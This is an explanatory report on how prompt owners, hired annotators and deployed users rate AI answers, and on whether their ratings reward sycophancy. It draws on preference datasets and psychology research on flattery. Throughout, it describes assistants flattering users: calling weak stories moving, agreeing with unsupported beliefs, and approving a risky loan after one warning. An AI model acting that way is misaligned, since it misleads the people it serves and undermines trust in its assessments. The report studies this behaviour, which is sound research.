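# Rating AI Answers About Oneself and About Others: How Hired Annotators and Users Reward Different Flattery

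## Who rates AI answers, and whose questions they are

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings of their answers, so that the assistants produce more of the kind people favour. Some raters are hired annotators, who usually follow written instructions. Others are deployed users, who use a released assistant for their own purposes and rate answers as they go. Researchers have long suspected that these ratings help make assistants sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Whether a rater rewards such answers may depend on whose question it was and whether the answer was about the rater.

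A writer might ask an assistant whether a short story is ready to send to magazines. The story is weak because nothing happens for the first two pages and the ending explains itself. One answer calls the story moving and tells the writer to send it out. The other points out both flaws and advises another draft. The writer picks the answer they think is better. A hired annotator, who has never met the writer and has a queue of other conversations to rate, reads the same story and answers and also picks one. Either choice could be used to train the assistant.

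### What a rating turns into

Preference data records people's choices between AI answers or the scores they give them. Developers need it because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the data a proxy signal for this reason, and notes that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The favoured answer may still be incorrect or poor, because people only preferred it to the alternative they were shown.

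One choice about one story teaches an assistant very little, so developers collect many thousands of choices and use them to train a second model, called the reward model. Each choice is stored as a prompt with a favoured answer and a rejected one, and the reward model learns to give the favoured answer the higher score. It can then score a new answer that no human has rated, estimating how well the people in the data would have liked it. The assistant generates answers in bulk, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely (the formula comes later, with the trained model). If raters tended to favour kind answers to weak stories, such answers will score well, and the assistant will give more of them, even to authors who wanted criticism.

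The data collected from raters contains almost no information about the raters themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built an early version of its assistant. The researchers asked raters how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, discarded the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally. In such data, the author's vote on the short story would look the same as the annotator's.

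Ratings also omit the rater's reasons. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call annotators' latitude in deciding which answer is better "discretion". Their example is a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Annotators will favour different replies depending on whether they care most about accuracy, sending the user to an expert, or calming the user down, and each of those aims is reasonable. So if the author and the annotator disagree about the short story, vanity is only one possible explanation. The author may put more weight on encouragement, as a teacher of beginners might, and the annotator on craft.

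Assistants can also pick up flattery from sources other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. This limits how much of the sycophancy can be blamed on raters, at least for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with public training recipes.

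### Four arrangements

Developers and researchers collect ratings in several ways, and second-hand descriptions can leave unclear who wrote the prompts. For example, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, describe Anthropic's raters as choosing answers "as if they had written the requests". According to Bai and colleagues, who ran the collection, the raters had written the requests themselves, which matters for a question about the rater's position.

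In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, hired annotators judged answers to other people's prompts. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations. ShareGPT, a set of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered, supplied the programming and multilingual prompts. WildChat, with about a million conversations, supplied the general and scientific ones. The users who wrote the prompts did not rate the answers. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators, and three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers. The finished dataset holds 40,476 such comparisons. Annotators could check facts with a search engine but not a chatbot, and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, without phrases like "I think that".

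In longer conversations, annotators are even further removed from the user who asked the question. Wang and colleagues did not want ChatGPT's text in their data, so they replaced its earlier replies with replies from other models. An annotator may therefore read a user's follow-up after an answer the user never saw.

The short story could appear in this dataset if the conversation before the answer stayed within 2,000 words. Much else that people ask about themselves could not, because the guidelines tell annotators to skip any prompt that contains a private person's name or address, or that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. One listed example is a user asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. Wang and colleagues also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, since this suggested that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something.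 Annotators might well split over a kind answer and a frank answer to a weak story.

Anthropic's helpfulness data came from paid workers who judged answers to prompts they had written for the task. Bai and colleagues hired them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the freelancing site Upwork. A worker typed a message asking for help, advice or a task to be done, saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. About twenty workers produced some 80% of the early data. Their instructions framed the judgment in the first person, as whether an answer was a thoughtful and honest attempt to "directly help me." The team warned workers about invented facts but did not expect them to check much, and found that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

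In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) also had paid participants write their own prompts, but gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and earned £9 an hour. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them or representing their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see.

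Some datasets mix the two arrangements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries chose among four answers at a time. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote others as well as every follow-up prompt. An annotator could therefore start by judging answers to a researcher's question and then judge answers to their own follow-ups.

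Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers write prompts and compare AI models' answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, deliberately put no sample prompt on the page. A visitor types whatever they like, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents people from voting on reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. Visitors are unpaid but use the models for free, and some come to test the models rather than to get something done. A vote on the short story might come from its author or from someone who pasted in an old story to see what would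 happen.

Deployed users give the least deliberate ratings. People using ChatGPT or Claude can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and Meta's assistant lets them add a heart. A press can carry a good deal of material with it. Anthropic stores the whole conversation behind a thumb for up to five years. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, accepts thumbs even from people who have opted out of having their conversations used for training, and it fed thumbs data into the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an extra reward signal. The author of the short story would normally see a single answer here, with no rival beside it. If that answer is the admiring one, the author can approve of it or ignore it but cannot prefer the frank one. (ChatGPT does sometimes show two answers and ask for a choice, as a screenshot in Lambert's book illustrates.)

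Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-inventor of commonly used training algorithms, with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Giving the two roles to different people might reduce sycophancy, but it makes live conversation impractical, because someone has to read the chosen answer and reply to it, and the person who asked is the natural one to do that. Wang and colleagues separated the roles by taking finished conversations and asking for a judgement only on the last answer.

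### Owning a question and having something at stake

Schulman's question is about who owns the prompt. A prompt owner is the person who wrote the prompt for their own purposes, and an outside rater is anyone judging an answer to a prompt they don't own. Self-relevance, which is separate from ownership, is the extent to which an answer evaluates the rater's own work, beliefs, character or conduct.

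A user who asks when their tax return is due is asking their own question. They know which country they live in and whether they are self-employed, and they will notice if the reply overlooks either fact. But the date won't make them feel clever or foolish, so the assistant has no way to flatter them, except perhaps by complimenting them on asking early.

An annotator rating answers to a stranger's question about whether abortion is wrong didn't ask the question and will never act on the answer. They may still have strong convictions about it, and an answer that treats those convictions as a mistake is a criticism of them as much as of the stranger. If anything, one would expect the annotator to reward answers that agree with their own view. When the stranger holds the opposite view, an answer that flatters the stranger will annoy the annotator, and the resulting preference data will discourage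 sycophancy towards the stranger for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

An author judging AI answers about their own story has both ownership and a stake, while an annotator judging the same answers has little or none of either. However, an annotator who writes fiction and likes slow openings may take frank criticism of one a little personally.

It is harder to tell whether paid prompt writers own their questions. A worker on Anthropic's task who asks how to introduce a new dog to the cat at home may have a dog and a cat, or may have just needed a prompt to submit. In the second case, the worker doesn't own the prompt in the sense used here, because they wrote it only for the pay. PRISM's participants probably came closer to owning their prompts when Kirk and colleagues asked them to raise something that represented their values. They also had more at stake than most people doing this kind of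 paid work.

Ownership affects a rating through what the rater knows, while self-relevance affects it through what the rater wants. The author may know that the narrator's flat voice is deliberate, that the magazine in question likes quiet openings, or that the frank answer has misread who is speaking on the last page. An outside rater would miss all of this and might reward a criticism that the author could show to be wrong. But the author also wants the story to be good. Either better information or wishful thinking could lead the author to pick the admiring answer, and the recorded rating doesn't show which did. With the tax question, only the owner's information affects the rating. Knowing what one meant to ask is different from knowing the answer, and an annotator with a search engine may judge the date better than the person who needed it.

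The arrangements differ in how much self-relevant material raters see. The exclusions in HelpSteer3-Preference remove many of the prompts in which the asker is the subject, while reactions from users of deployed assistants tend to include more of this material. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and that the hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what they call "AI bonding". Comparing annotators' choices with users' reactions therefore mixes differences in who is judging with differences in what they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a related point about the datasets they compared. They suggest, as a possible explanation they did not test, that a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply choose the answer they like, while an annotator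 on Community Alignment may think more consciously about questions of value.

### What the author may want from the answer

People with something at stake do not always want praise. Psychologists distinguish several motives people bring to information about themselves, and three of them matter here.

Self-enhancement is the motive to hear good things about oneself. The author picks the admiring answer because they enjoy reading that their story is moving.

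Self-verification is the desire to have one's view of oneself confirmed, even when that view is unfavourable. An author who has believed for years that they cannot write endings picks the answer that criticises their ending because it agrees with them.

Self-assessment is the motive to learn the truth about oneself. An author with this motive picks the answer that seems to be based on a closer reading of their story, because they would rather fix the opening now than learn from repeated rejections that it needs work.

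A single rating is not enough to tell which motive produced it. Authors who want the truth will choose the frank answer, but so will authors who want their low opinion of themselves confirmed. Authors who are sure of their talent will choose the admiring answer whether they want to feel good or to have their opinion of themselves confirmed. Telling the motives apart requires measuring what the author believed beforehand, and neither Chatbot Arena votes nor thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings include that information.

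### Four forms of flattery

The assistant can endorse the author's beliefs, work, conduct or self-view, and all four could come up in the same conversation. It agrees with a belief if the author remarks that magazines only publish people with connections and it goes along with this without any evidence. It praises work if it calls the weak story moving. If the plot retells a friend's divorce without the friend's knowledge, and the assistant assures the author that all writers do this, it approves of conduct. It confirms a self-view, which need not be flattering, if it accepts on the strength of one story that the author is a born writer or is hopeless at endings.

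Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort sycophantic answers along similar lines, by what the assistant wrongly endorses. Their categories are claims about the world, moral and interpersonal judgements, beliefs about oneself, the user's actions and outputs, and false beliefs about the AI itself, such as a special bond with the user. The "actions and outputs" category groups plans and decisions with creative work. In one example, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, and the assistant gives one warning and then helps find a good interest rate. This report counts the loan example as approval of conduct, separate from praise for creative work, because people can be vain about a poem but defensive about a loan, and a rater may tolerate flattery about one but not the other.

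Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw the fine line between work and self-view by asking whether the answer evaluates the piece of work or a belief the user holds about themselves. "This is a brilliant story" praises the work, while "you are a brilliant writer" confirms a self-view if the author already thought so. Any of these kinds of flattery can also work by omission. An answer that discusses the story's imagery warmly and accurately but never mentions the ending flatters the author, even though everything it says is true.

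Agreement is not a fault in itself. If the story were good, the admiring answer would be right, and a rater who chose it would be rewarding accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore judge whether a user's claim holds up before they judge the assistant's reply. This is difficult for claims that only the user can check, such as that their boss shouted at them that morning. They presume that such a claim reflects something real unless it shows signs of distorted thinking, such as grandiose beliefs about one's own abilities. An outside rater has to make a similar presumption, while the user knows what the boss did, though perhaps not how the boss saw it.

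## How people judge praise of themselves and praise of someone else

Psychologists' experiments on flattery between people usually involve a flatterer, a target who receives the flattery, and an observer who sees someone else receive it. An author rating an AI assistant's answer about their own short story is much like the target, and an annotator reading that answer is much like the observer.

Most of this research defines flattery by its purpose. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines it as praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to win another person's liking for their own gain. Ingratiation is the broader term for anything people do to be liked, including favours, smiles and agreement. A true compliment can therefore be flattery if the speaker wants something, whereas an assistant's praise is sycophantic only if it is more favourable than the facts justify.

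### Targets and observers of the same flattery

Jones, Stires and colleagues made an early comparison in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (1968). The psychologist Roos Vonk describes the usual method in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*. Some participants meet an actor who ingratiates himself with them, and others watch the same episode directed at someone else. Since both groups see the same behaviour, researchers can attribute a difference in their opinions of the actor to whether they were targets or observers. According to Vonk, observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while targets are less suspicious, like the ingratiator and become more willing to do him favours.

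*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation made people like the ingratiator more but only slightly improved their ratings of the ingratiator's performance. The size of the effect depended on, among other things, how obvious the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post, tabulates results from Gordon's 69 studies by tactic. Flattery raised evaluations by 0.31 standard deviations and agreeing with someone's opinions raised them by 0.23, while self-promotion lowered them by 0.17. The post also reports that ingratiation worked much better in laboratories than in real workplaces, where its average effect was negative. According to the post, this difference disappears after accounting for how transparent the ingratiation was.

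*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined 18 articles on how job candidates' attempts to make a good impression relate to their ratings. The correlation was 0.27 when the interviewer, the target of these attempts, gave the rating. It was 0.11 when an onlooker did, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For tactics aimed at the other person, such as praise, agreement and favours, the correlations were 0.21 for interviewers and 0.09 for onlookers. The onlooker figure rests on only four samples with 396 people in total, and the margins of error overlap, so the true gap may be smaller.

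Peck and Levashina attribute the gap to the demands of interviewing rather than to vanity. Interviewers have to ask questions, keep up a conversation and give a rating straight afterwards, which makes it hard to separate a candidate's charm from the candidate's ability. They suggest that if charm is irrelevant to the job, one person might ask the questions and another give the rating. Schulman raised a similar separation between prompt writer and rater. But Peck and Levashina also point out that charm may be part of the job, in which case the interviewer is right to count it. An author who finds an encouraging answer useful could likewise argue that encouragement should count in the rating.

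### Why praise works on its target

One explanation is that most people have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate to them. Rogers and colleagues use this to explain why targets of flattery so often fail to examine the flatterer's motives. Vonk made a related argument in a 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, and the encyclopedia entry applies it to both parties. The flatterer wants something and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to look at the exchange critically.

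Another explanation is reciprocity. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and a compliment can make them feel obliged to return the favour. Rogers and colleagues cite research in which people responded to compliments with favourable treatment. People could respond this way even if they didn't believe the compliment.

*Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, tested flattery that its targets could see through. Participants read an advertisement for a new department store that praised their excellent sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, most of them recognised this as an attempt to sell clothes. The researchers measured participants' considered opinion of the store (the explicit attitude) and their gut reaction to it (the implicit attitude). The implicit attitude was more favourable,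 and it better predicted how likely participants said they were to shop at the store or join its club. The paper's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Does insincere flattery work?*, describes the two attitudes as existing side by side. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, gives the sample as 55 students and reports that they still rated the store more highly a few days later. The sample was small, and people who say they would shop at a store may not do so.

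Neither explanation fits this result well. The participants did examine the store's motives, and the praise still affected them. They also had little to reciprocate, since a leaflet that praises every reader's taste expresses no regard for any particular reader.

A further experiment in the same paper suggests that flattery works because people enjoy feeling good about themselves. Before reading the flattery, some participants wrote about a part of their personality they wanted to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the implicit attitudes of those who had just criticised themselves and a weaker effect on those who had just affirmed themselves. If praise worked mainly by matching people's good opinion of themselves, it should have had a stronger effect after self-affirmation. So a writer who has just received a rejection letter may respond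 more to an admiring answer than one who has just sold a story. However, a few minutes of self-criticism differs from a settled belief that one can't write, and someone with that belief might reject the praise, as self-verification would predict.

People still prefer praise that they think is sincere. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received sincere praise, flattery or a neutral control message from on-screen faces. They recognised the flattery, but it still made them happier than the neutral message did, and they liked the flattering face more than the neutral one. Sincere praise made them happier still, and they liked the sincere face most. Participants who scored higher on praise-seeking differed less in how much they liked the sincere and flattering faces (a correlation of −0.42). The experiment compared flattery with a neutral message, whereas the writer of the weak story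 is choosing between admiration and criticism, so the preference for the admiring answer could be stronger.

### Checking bad news harder than good

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez directly studied how closely people scrutinise news about themselves, using medical news instead of compliments. Students tested their own saliva with a paper strip, supposedly to find out whether they lacked an enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The researchers told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and told others it meant they had the deficiency. Those given the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

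The students with good news had just as much reason to doubt the strip, but they were satisfied sooner. This suggests that the short story's author will read the frank answer looking for mistakes and the admiring answer mainly for pleasure. If the frank answer is that nothing happens for two pages, the author will go back and find an event on page one that contradicts this. They may well be right about that event, but they are less likely to check whether the admiring answer also contains a mistake.

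This asymmetry makes it hard to learn much from the reasons people give. An author who rejects the frank answer can often name a real error in it, because they looked for one, and may sincerely believe that the error is why they rejected it. A reader with no stake in the story would probably have checked both answers with equal care but, without the author's knowledge of the story, might have missed the error.

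### What observers hold against flattery

An observer gets none of the pleasure of being praised and can pay more attention to the flatterer's motives. Vonk points out that flattery of a superior is especially easy to recognise, because the flatterer clearly depends on the person being praised. In 1998, Vonk reported that observers suspect and dislike people who behave likeably towards their superiors. This suspicion may need little thought. *Impressions of impression management* argues that people infer hidden motives such as ingratiation as spontaneously as they infer other traits. Its participants read short descriptions of ambiguous behaviour, such as John offering to help paint his boss's house, which could mean that he is helpful or that he is ingratiating himself.

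A researcher who studied flattery wrote in Fortune (2016) that people tend to form better opinions of those who flatter them, while onlookers tend to like the flatterer less. *'I disdain the company of flatterers!'* (2024) used a survey and two scenario experiments to examine when employees ostracise a colleague they have seen ingratiate himself.

Observers can also dislike a flatterer whom they believe to be sincere. In clothing-store experiments reported in *Observing flattery* (Chan and Sengupta, 2013), participants overheard a salesperson praising another customer's sense of style. According to PsyPost's *The price of envy*, the researchers varied how sincere the compliment seemed by changing its timing. It came either while the customer was still deciding, when it looked like a sales technique, or after the customer had paid, when the salesperson had little left to gain. Participants'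 immediate reaction to the salesperson was negative even when the compliment seemed sincere.

Chan and Sengupta attribute this reaction to envy. When people hear someone else's clothes praised, they compare themselves with that person, and the comparison is unpleasant. According to a summary by HKUST (2016), Sengupta's university, thinking about the salesperson's sincerity should produce a fairer opinion, but the initial dislike remains underneath it. Chan and Sengupta also found that envy can lead observers to act in ways that benefit the flatterer.

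Observers may therefore not be neutral judges. They may like flatterers too little because hearing someone else praised is unpleasant, just as targets may like them too much because being praised is pleasant. Researchers can't tell which group is closer to the truth by comparing the two. They would need an independent measure of whether the customer was well dressed.

Observers don't always react badly, though. In the first experiment of Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae*, 63 Italian students read a speech by an invented candidate for a university board. Each student read one of three versions, in which the candidate praised the students of the reader's own department, praised the philosophy students, or gave no praise. The students whose department he praised rated him higher than those who read no praise. Ratings from those who read his praise of the philosophy students fell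 in between and didn't differ reliably from either group's.

Cavazza and Guidetti suspected that students from two departments had too much in common, so for a second experiment they recruited 175 students and had the candidate address either university students or farmers. Across the two experiments, praise improved opinions of the candidate among observers as well as among the people he praised, and suspicion of his motives didn't explain the results. They think observers credit a speaker with the qualities he sees in others, so a candidate who speaks warmly of farmers seems warm himself. The observers' reaction differs sharply from the usual findings about office flattery, possibly because the candidate praised a whole group in public, so no individual rival received the compliment.

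### How observers judge the person who gives in

Rogers and colleagues studied observers' opinions of the target instead of the flatterer. They ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. *Supplemental Materials for Too Naïve to Lead* describes one study's scenario, in which the participant watches a doctoral student looking for a job praise a senior professor's papers at an academic conference. The researchers wanted to know what observers would think of a powerful person who then did the flatterer a favour.

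Observers often concluded that the leader had fallen for the flattery. They saw the leader as naive and less competent, felt less committed to the leader, and considered the organisation less fair. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to observers projecting their own scepticism onto the leader. Observers find the flattery obviously self-serving and assume that any sensible leader would too. If the leader grants the favour anyway, they infer that the leader didn't notice the flatterer's motive.

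That inference can be wrong, as Rogers and colleagues acknowledge. The professor may know that the student wants a job but recommend the student because the work is good. Someone reviewing AI ratings could make the same mistake about the author. If the author gives the admiring answer a thumbs-up, a reviewer who finds the answer gushing may decide that the author believed the praise. But the author may have discounted the praise and approved of the answer because it correctly explained the flat narrator.

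Observers' opinions of a leader's warmth were less consistent. A favour looks generous to the person who receives it but unfair to everyone else. Rogers and colleagues found that rewarding a flatterer could make a leader seem warmer to observers who didn't already know the leader, but generally not to those who did. Their work built on experiments by Foulk and Long in which participants saw a subordinate interact with a supervisor. Insurance Journal's *‘Kissing Up’ to the Boss Has Unintended Consequences* (2016) reports that participants who imagined being new to the job thought the supervisor was warmer if the subordinate had been ingratiating, even after hearing that the supervisor was unpleasant and ineffective. Participants who imagined being contractors about to leave showed no such effect. Newcomers may want to believe the best of a boss they have to work with, so they aren't really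 disinterested observers either.

### Choosing what a stranger hears

The observers discussed so far only judged flattery by other people. Annotators instead choose which answer would be better for someone else to receive, and people making such choices may flatter a stranger themselves.

*Enhancing Others Through Information Selection* (Shen, Earl and Albarracin, 2025) reports seven experiments on this with 3,117 participants. In the first, participants believed that an online partner, whom the researchers had invented, was taking a new personality test. They saw a pleasant profile of the partner, an offensive one, or none. They then received a note in which the partner had either done well and thought the test was good, or done badly and called it "complete garbage".

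Participants then chose articles for the partner to read. Four of the eight titles supported the test and four questioned it, and the researchers said there was no right or wrong choice. An article supporting the test would please a partner who had done well, while one attacking it would comfort a partner who had done badly. Participants favoured the flattering articles when the partner was likable and when they knew nothing about the partner, but showed no such preference when the partner seemed offensive.

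One later experiment tested whether participants were confirming what the partner already believed. The partner expressed no self-serving opinion of the test, and participants still chose flattering articles. They also did so when the researchers gave them objective information about whether the test was valid, so some knowingly passed on articles that were wrong. Shen and colleagues trace the bias to an interest in pleasing others. When they gave participants the goal of providing accurate information in the final experiment, participants no longer preferred flattering articles.

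The same person may scorn a colleague for praising the boss and yet comfort a stranger by saying that a test the stranger failed was worthless. The colleague seems to want a promotion, while the person comforting a stranger expects nothing in return. An annotator comparing answers about a weak story might likewise feel sorry for its author and choose the admiring answer out of kindness. The annotator would then be rewarding flattery for a reason unrelated to their own self-image.

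Shen's participants thought that their partner would read the articles they chose, but in HelpSteer3-Preference the prompt's author would never see the annotator's choice, so the annotator has nobody to please. Annotators may still imagine the author reading the answer, especially if the prompt mentions a sick mother or a tenth rejection. However, any guidelines that stress accuracy might have the same effect as the instruction in the final experiment.

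### Reasoning about someone else's trouble

People also reason differently about their own conflicts than about other people's. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross called this "Solomon's paradox" in a 2014 paper, after the biblical king who gave others wise advice but managed his own affairs badly. They asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful, and then to describe how the situation might develop.

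Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's relationship than about their own, meaning they were more likely to recognise the limits of what they knew, consider other people's points of view, look for compromise, and allow that things might turn out in several ways. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to think about their own relationship as if it were happening to someone else. Older participants showed the same difference as younger ones.

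This matters most for flattery about conduct. Suppose the author asks the assistant whether it was wrong to put a friend's divorce into a story without the friend's permission. One answer says that all writers do this, and another asks how the friend might feel on reading it. An annotator seems more likely than the author to notice that the friend has a side. However, Grossmann and Kross measured how people reasoned, not whether they reached the right conclusion. The annotator wouldn't know if the friend had once asked to be in a story, and someone who knows little about a quarrel can easily admit the limits of their knowledge.

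### When the flatterer is a machine

Nearly all these experiments used human flatterers or messages from human organisations, but older work on computers suggests that targets also respond to praise from machines. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises three such studies. Reeves and Nass found that people who received written flattery from a computer performed better and liked the computer more than people who received no feedback or criticism. Lee found that flattery also improved people's evaluations of the computer's performance. Johnson and Gardner found that only participants with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery much as people respond to a human's, so it is hard to attribute the effect to beginners mistaking a program for a person.

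Much of how people respond to praise of themselves probably carries over to praise from an AI assistant. An author can enjoy reading that their story is moving whether or not the assistant was moved, and can examine criticism more closely than praise regardless of who wrote either. Reciprocity is more doubtful, because an assistant has no career for the author to advance, but a grateful user could still return the favour by pressing the thumbs-up button.

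The observer's reaction is harder to predict because much of it depends on whether the observer sees a motive. John might want a raise from the boss whose house he is painting, but an assistant isn't hoping for anything from the author. An annotator who sees no motive may find an admiring answer merely friendly, and may even think better of the assistant for it, as Cavazza and Guidetti's observers did of the candidate. But the department store's leaflet had no motive either, and readers attributed one to the store. An annotator who thinks AI companies use praise to keep their customers could likewise be suspicious of the assistant.

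Annotators may feel less envy than Chan and Sengupta's participants, who overheard praise for another shopper's clothes and could easily compare that shopper's style with their own. An annotator rating answers to programming questions and feedback on short stories has fewer occasions for such comparisons, though one who also writes fiction might resent seeing a weak story called brilliant.

Most of the experiments measured how much people liked the flatterer, whereas AI raters judge an answer. Gordon found that flattery had a much smaller effect on ratings of performance than on liking, but that result may not carry over to AI answers, because an employee's compliments are usually separate from the work the boss has to evaluate. A boss can enjoy a compliment on their haircut and still see that the employee's sales figures are wrong. When an author asks an AI whether their story is any good,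 the praise is the answer they have to rate. To judge whether it is accurate, they have to decide whether the story is good, and they already have an opinion about that and a reason to want the praise to be true.

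## What hired annotators reward when the question is not theirs

An annotator rating the same two answers has no such reason to want the praise to be true, because the story is somebody else's. But the annotator still has to choose between them as part of a job, with instructions, a rate of pay and somebody checking the results. Each of these can favor the admiring answer, mostly for reasons other than vanity.

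### Guessing what a stranger wanted

An annotator usually knows nothing about the person who wrote a prompt beyond the prompt itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train its reward model, and the contractors couldn't see what the customers planned to do with the answers. They marked about 8% of these prompts as ambiguous.

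In its instructions for the final tests of the model, OpenAI told contractors that a helpful answer follows the user's intention, even when the user has asked the wrong question. Contractors therefore had to guess the intention, and the prompt's tone may be their only clue. If the short story's author writes "I'm finally happy with this one, is it ready to send out?", they seem to want a yes. An annotator may then choose the admiring answer because it appears to do what the author asked. The author, unlike the annotator, knows whether they wanted a yes or were nervous and hoping for a careful reader.

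For borderline cases, the contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive if they needed help with the task. Imagining themselves in the place of the prompt's author may help them notice an answer that would be useless in practice, but it may also make them share some of the author's wish for good news. Grossmann and Kross's participants reasoned less wisely about a betrayal when they imagined it as their own.

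InstructGPT's contractors had few chances to reward flattery about a user's conduct. Only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice, and about 1% asked for a moral judgement. The contractors mostly ranked text that customers had requested, such as summaries and product copy.

### Instructions that point both ways

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data from a crowd would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. In their written guidance, they said that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, that helping someone in a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, and that lying isn't helpful. A worker comparing the two answers about the story could follow this guidance by choosing either the admiring one for its friendliness or the frank one for its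 honesty.

The order of priorities matters too. OpenAI told the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, then reversed the order for the final tests. Under the training instructions, an annotator who believes that beginners need encouragement could choose the admiring answer while thinking it less accurate. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that vague instructions can lead annotators to judge a slightly different task from the one researchers intended. An annotator asked which answer is better feedback can easily end up judging which is nicer.

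Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how freely annotators use this latitude. They took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favoured. When every principle that favoured either answer favoured the same one, human annotators still chose the other in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Some of those choices may have been sensible, since GPT-4o could have misjudged what a principle required. The figures also come from conversations about harm, so they show that annotators depart from plausible rules, but not that they do so in favour of flattery.

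Clear instructions can discourage annotators from rewarding flattery. OpenAI told contractors that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise. Bai and colleagues suggested that workers ask the assistant why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and said they wanted it to contradict the user. An annotator who follows these examples will penalise agreement with an obvious falsehood. Neither example helps with matters of judgement, such as whether a story's ending explains too much.

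### Trusting what sounds confident

The annotator should then check whether the answers are accurate, which takes time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined whether paid crowdworkers do this well. One group rated the overall quality of AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group marked specific faults in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

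In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a subset of the texts for errors themselves. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious texts than in texts with the models' normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, because good answers may also sound more assured.

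Flattering agreement is easy to write confidently. "Yes, this is ready to send out" needs no qualification, but fair criticism of a story often comes with several. An annotator short of time may mistake these qualifications for signs of a weak answer.

First impressions may also affect other judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, although they had instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt. An annotator who likes a friendly answer may likewise judge its facts less strictly.

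### The motives that remain

Praise for a stranger's story doesn't raise the annotator's self-regard, so the most direct form of self-enhancement doesn't affect the rating. Neither does self-verification about being a writer, unless the annotator also writes and sees their own habits in the story.

Annotators still have their own opinions about what a stranger asks, as with the question about abortion. An annotator whose writing has been rejected a few times may be glad to see the assistant agree that magazines only publish people with connections, while one who edits a magazine would probably rate the same answer lower.

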